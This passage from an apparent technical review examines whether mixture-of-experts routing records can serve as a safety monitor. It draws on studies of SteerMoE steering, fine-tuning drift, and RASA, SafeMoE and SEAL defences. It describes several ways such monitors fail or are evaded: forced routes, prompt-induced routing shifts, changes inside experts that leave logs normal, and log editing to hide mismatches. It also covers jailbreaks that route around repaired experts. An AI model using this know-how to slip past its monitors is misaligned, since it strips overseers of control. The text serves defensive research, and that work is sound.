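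The edit takes place between the router and top-k selection. SteerMoE first converts the logits to log-weights, s = log softmax(z). It then raises a promoted expert's score to just above the highest in the layer, or lowers a suppressed expert's score to just below the lowest, and applies the softmax again. In the earlier four-expert example, the logits (2, 1, 0, −1) give scores of −0.44, −1.44, −2.44 and −3.44. Promoting expert 4 with a margin of 0.01 raises its score to −0.43:

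| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Selected, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights before the edit | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 1 and 2 |
| Weights after the edit | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 1 and 4 |

Expert 4 displaces expert 2 because the layer still runs only two experts.

Across six models and 11 benchmarks, steering raised faithfulness by up to 27 percentage points and the share of safe answers by up to 20, though most gains were smaller. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, faithfulness improved from 28% to 45% on questions about documents that contradict each other, but only from 52% to 57% on documents with altered facts. The same model's share of safe answers on a jailbreak benchmark rose from 7% to 27%, so most of its answers were still unsafe. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* reports gains of only two to four points from SteerMoE on three other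 kinds of jailbreak. Steering in the opposite direction makes models less safe.

These results show that a model's behaviour can change while its weights stay the same. Even steering for safety can make a monitor unreliable. If an operator promotes an expert for every token, the count of how often that expert runs no longer depends on the text.

### Reading the router before or after an edit

A monitor can read the router's scores before or after an edit. The scores before the edit show which experts the router would have chosen, and those after it show which experts ran. In the planning experiments described earlier, Wang and colleagues also edited the scores before recalculating the weights and the selection. RouteScan's thread counts come from the experts that ran, so they would reflect the edited routes.

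Neither reading is sufficient alone. While the model processes a prompt, steering does not change the pre-edit scores in the first steered layer, so a monitor that reads only those scores would not detect it. In later layers, even the pre-edit scores can change. In the example, the token's hidden state contains the output of expert 4 instead of expert 2, and later routers compute their logits from that state. Attention spreads the change to later tokens. Once the model writes a different word, the routing can differ in every layer, including those before the first steered layer.

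A comparison of steered and unsteered answers mixes the edit itself with its effects on later layers and the effects of different text. Running both versions of the model on the same fixed text removes the effects of different text. Logging the scores before and after the edit in every layer then separates the edit from its effects on later layers.

A monitor that records both the router logits and the selected experts can check that they match. The selected experts should be those with the highest logits, after allowing for any load-balancing correction. If they aren't, something changed the selection after the router computed the logits. A mismatch isn't necessarily suspicious, because training software that reuses recorded routes also causes one. The check misses changes made before the logits are computed, because an altered hidden state or router matrix produces logits and selections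 that still match. Someone who can edit the routes may also be able to edit the log to hide the mismatch.

### Fine-tuning and drift

Some evidence suggests that routing is stable during a model's original training. Fayyaz and colleagues recount that OLMoE's routing largely settled within the first 1% of that training, especially in the deeper layers. Later training can still change it. *Router Drift Control* (2026) describes a method for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its own answers. The method predicts new routes because recorded ones go out of date as training continues.

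The most relevant measurements for safety come from Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*. They define safety routing drift as

d = KL(g_before ‖ g_after)

where g_before and g_after are the routing weights at the last token of a harmful prompt, before and after fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning swaps the weights of experts 1 and 2 in the four-expert example, from (0.64, 0.24, 0.09, 0.03) to (0.24, 0.64, 0.09, 0.03). With natural logarithms, the drift is about 0.41, even though the same two experts still process the token. Drift of this kind would affect a detector that reads weights but not one that reads only selections.

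Kim and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on two datasets, one of 5,500 ordinary instructions and the other of 5,000 dialogue-summarising examples mixed with 500 harmful examples. Drift grew as training continued on both datasets, and it was larger on the one with harmful examples. After training on the mixed data, OLMoE gave unsafe answers to 62% of harmful prompts, up from 0%.

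Drift correlated strongly with the share of unsafe answers, but both rose during training, and any two quantities that rise over the same period will be correlated. The correlation alone is therefore weak evidence that drift causes unsafe answers.

In the main experiments, fine-tuning trained only small additions to the attention weights, which in OLMoE amounted to about 0.015% of the model's parameters. It left the routers and experts unchanged, but it changed the hidden states that reached the routers. So an operator can't confirm that a detector is still valid by checking that the router's weights are the same.

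Drift was also largest in OLMoE's upper layers. The detector by Yang and colleagues worked as well with only the late layers as with all layers, so drift may be greatest where the signal is most useful. But the two results come from different models, and no one has tested them together.

How much accuracy a detector loses depends on the direction of the drift as well as its size. If fine-tuning lowers the detector's score by the same amount for every prompt, some harmful prompts fall below the threshold, but lowering the threshold fixes this because the prompts are still ranked in the same order. If harmful and harmless prompts move in different directions, the detector may need retraining. Kim and colleagues measured drift only on harmful prompts and didn't test a detector, so their results don't show which kind of drift would occur.

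### Safety training that changes only the route

Safety training can move routes in a way that makes a monitor's readings misleading. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, the researchers trained all of OLMoE's parameters to refuse jailbreaks. They then made the trained model use the original model's routes while it processed each prompt, but let it generate the answer normally. The table gives the share of answers that were harmless.

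| Jailbreak | Original model | After safety training | After safety training, original routes restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 47% | 99% | 61% |
| DeepInception | 10% | 100% | 54% |
| Persuasion | 24% | 100% | 55% |

Restoring the original routes removed between half and three quarters of the safety improvement. The safety training had also made the model use the experts most associated with successful jailbreaks 15% to 18% less. The researchers conclude that the training worked partly by steering jailbreaks away from unsafe experts without repairing those experts. Some repair did take place, since the model with restored routes was still safer than the original.

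The fall may have another cause. The experts and routers had been trained together, so forcing any other routes on the new experts might do damage. A control with random route changes of the same size would help separate the two explanations. By comparison, the researchers' own method, RASA, lost only four to six points when they restored the original routes. But RASA's routes were already close to the original ones, so restoring them changed less.

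A detector trained on the original model may associate jailbreaks with the unsafe experts. After safety training, jailbreaks use those experts less, so the detector's scores may fall. An operator could take the lower scores to mean that the danger has gone. But the unsafe experts are still in the model, and a later change in routing could bring them back into use.

### When behaviour and routing come apart

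Three findings about attacks bear on whether someone can remove the trace and keep the harmful behaviour. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* provides evidence that inputs alone can shift routing and weaken refusals. Fayyaz and colleagues found that some routing configurations produce harmful output even in models with safety training. In *SEAL*, Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) report that changes inside the experts can weaken refusals without edits to the router.

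The last finding is the most serious for a behaviour monitor because a routing record leaves out what the experts compute. An expert's output can change while its routing weight stays the same. Routes in later layers depend on the earlier experts' outputs, so they may still change, but the change can be very small.

RASA shows that two models can have nearly the same routing but behave very differently. It repairs the unsafe experts and keeps the routing close to the original. On the three kinds of jailbreak in the table, the repaired OLMoE gave harmless answers every time, while its routing weights had a KL divergence of only 0.004 to 0.006 from those of the original model. Ordinary safety training changed the routing five to nine times as much. When the researchers returned only the repaired experts to their original state, the share of harmless answers fell from 100% to 31%. Doing the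 same to an equal number of random experts lowered it only to 92%.

The table shows what a monitor sees in each combination of changes.

| | Routing about the same | Routing changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour about the same** | The log looks normal, and the detector's calibration should hold. | The detector's scores may shift, causing false alarms or missed requests, even though the model is no more dangerous. |
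| **Behaviour changed** | The log looks normal. A request monitor can still flag harmful prompts, but a behaviour monitor misses the change. | The log shows a change, but not whether the model has become safer or less safe. |

Routing can change with little effect on the model's behaviour when new software flips near-ties between experts, or when an operator runs fewer experts per token, as Shrestha and colleagues did for search queries.

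When a model's routes and behaviour both change, the amount of routing drift doesn't show whether the model now refuses more or less. Ordinary safety training and fine-tuning on harmful examples both moved OLMoE's routes, but the safety training made it refuse more jailbreaks and the fine-tuning made it refuse less. To tell these apart, an operator has to test how the model answers harmful prompts. A request monitor has an easier task, since it only needs harmful and harmless prompts to be routed differently in a way its detector still recognises. But an attacker who can shift the routing through the prompt may erase that difference.

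### Watching for abnormal routes and combining signals

Forced routes may look abnormal. In the SteerMoE example, the promoted expert has a weight of 0.402 and the previous leader 0.398. If the edit used the same margin for every token, the ratio between these two weights would be the same throughout the layer, which would be very unlikely in ordinary text. A monitor that read the weights after the edit could easily detect this.

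Other changes may be harder to detect. A prompt that shifts the routing works through the normal router, and harmless text in a rare language may look just as unusual. Checking every request for abnormal routes would also have the same false-alarm problem as detecting harm.

A more practical check is to run a fixed set of prompts after each update and compare their routes with saved ones. Because harmless fine-tuning also causes drift, an alarm would mean only that the operator should test the model and the detector again.

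Operators can also combine routing with hidden states, expert outputs or a classifier that reads the answer. Expert outputs and answers are most useful when behaviour changes but routing doesn't. If two detectors each miss 10% of harmful requests and their misses are independent, only 1% of harmful requests get past both. Misses by a routing probe and a hidden-state probe may not be independent, because the router computes its scores from the hidden state. An input that changes the hidden state can mislead both probes, and an adversary who knows about both would look for such inputs. Combining detectors also increases false alarms. If each of two detectors independently flags 1% of harmless requests, together they flag about 2%.

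Monitoring many experts and layers is safer than monitoring a few, because studies that make different comparisons disagree about where the important ones are. Fayyaz and colleagues compared refusals with harmful answers and found the experts most linked to safety mainly in the middle layers. RASA compared jailbreaks with plain requests and chose 86% to 96% of its experts from the first four of OLMoE's 16 layers. It favored early layers mainly because they varied more between batches of prompts, and the average difference between jailbreaks and plain requests was similar in all layers. Kim and colleagues compared a model before and after fine-tuning and found the most drift in the upper layers.

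### Training for stable or widely spread safety

Developers can also train a model so that its safety depends less on fragile routes. Kim and colleagues propose SafeMoE, which penalizes drift in the routes for 100 harmful prompts during fine-tuning. In the OLMoE run with harmful examples, it reduced unsafe answers from 62% to 5% and added about 2% to the training time. Keeping the routes near their original state should also help an older detector stay calibrated, though the paper doesn't test this. The method works for a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data, but someone with a copy of the weights can leave out the penalty.

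RASA first trains the unsafe experts with the routes fixed, then trains the router to route jailbreaks similarly to the plain harmful requests that the model refuses. The new routing may help a detector trained on plain requests, because jailbreaks would look more like its training data, but it may hurt a detector that relied on the unusual routing of jailbreaks. None of the studies covered here tests either effect.

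SEAL trains only the shared experts, which process every token regardless of routing. Meng and colleagues report that compliance with harmful prompts fell from 61% to 9% in DeepSeekMoE-16B and from 21% to 2% in GLM-4.7-Flash. A record of routed experts omits the shared ones, so a monitor could detect this change only through its indirect effects on later routes.

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has a very small shared expert, was a partial exception. SEAL lowered its compliance with harmful prompts from 6% to 1%. But when Meng and colleagues disabled parts of the routed experts, the model with SEAL complied with 13% of the prompts, and the model without it with 6%. They suggest that most of this model's safety lies in its routed experts, and that training the shared expert shifted the routing in a way the damaged experts couldn't make up for.

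The paper also claims in its abstract that combining SEAL with router-level defences lowers compliance to 4.8%. In the results, however, that figure comes from training shared and routed experts together, and the discussion lists combining SEAL with methods that protect the router as future work.

### Tests against an informed adversary

A defence can work well against existing attacks and fail against someone who knows how it works. The replies differ in how far researchers have tested this:

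| Reply | Test against an adversary who knows about it |
|---|---|
| Check for abnormal routes | None in the studies covered here |
| Combine several signals | None for combinations that include routing |
| SafeMoE | None reported; the tests vary the share of harmful training data |
| RASA | One type of attack, on OLMoE |
| SEAL | Only the choice of which experts to attack |

In the most demanding test, an adversary with full access to the model tried to obtain harmful answers while keeping its inputs away from the experts that RASA repairs. It succeeded in 85% of attempts on the original model, 60% after ordinary safety training and 12% after RASA. This is good evidence that repairing experts makes routing around them less effective, but the test covered only one type of attack on one fairly small model. Against an adversary that adapted over several turns of conversation, an extended version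 of RASA raised the share of harmless answers from 20% to between 45% and 55%, so about half the attempts still worked.

In SEAL's tests, the adversary knew that the shared experts had extra protection and could attack the routed ones instead. Meng and colleagues did not test an adversary who used more detailed knowledge of how the protection works.

All these tests measure whether the model gives harmful answers, not whether a monitor detects the attack, so the 12% for RASA is not the share of attacks that a routing detector would miss. RouteScan's jailbreak tests do measure detection, but they use attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. A direct test would fix the false-positive rate in advance, give the adversary access to the detector's score, and count an attempt as successful only if the model gave a harmful answer and the detector failed to flag the request. None of the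 routing studies covered here reports such a test.
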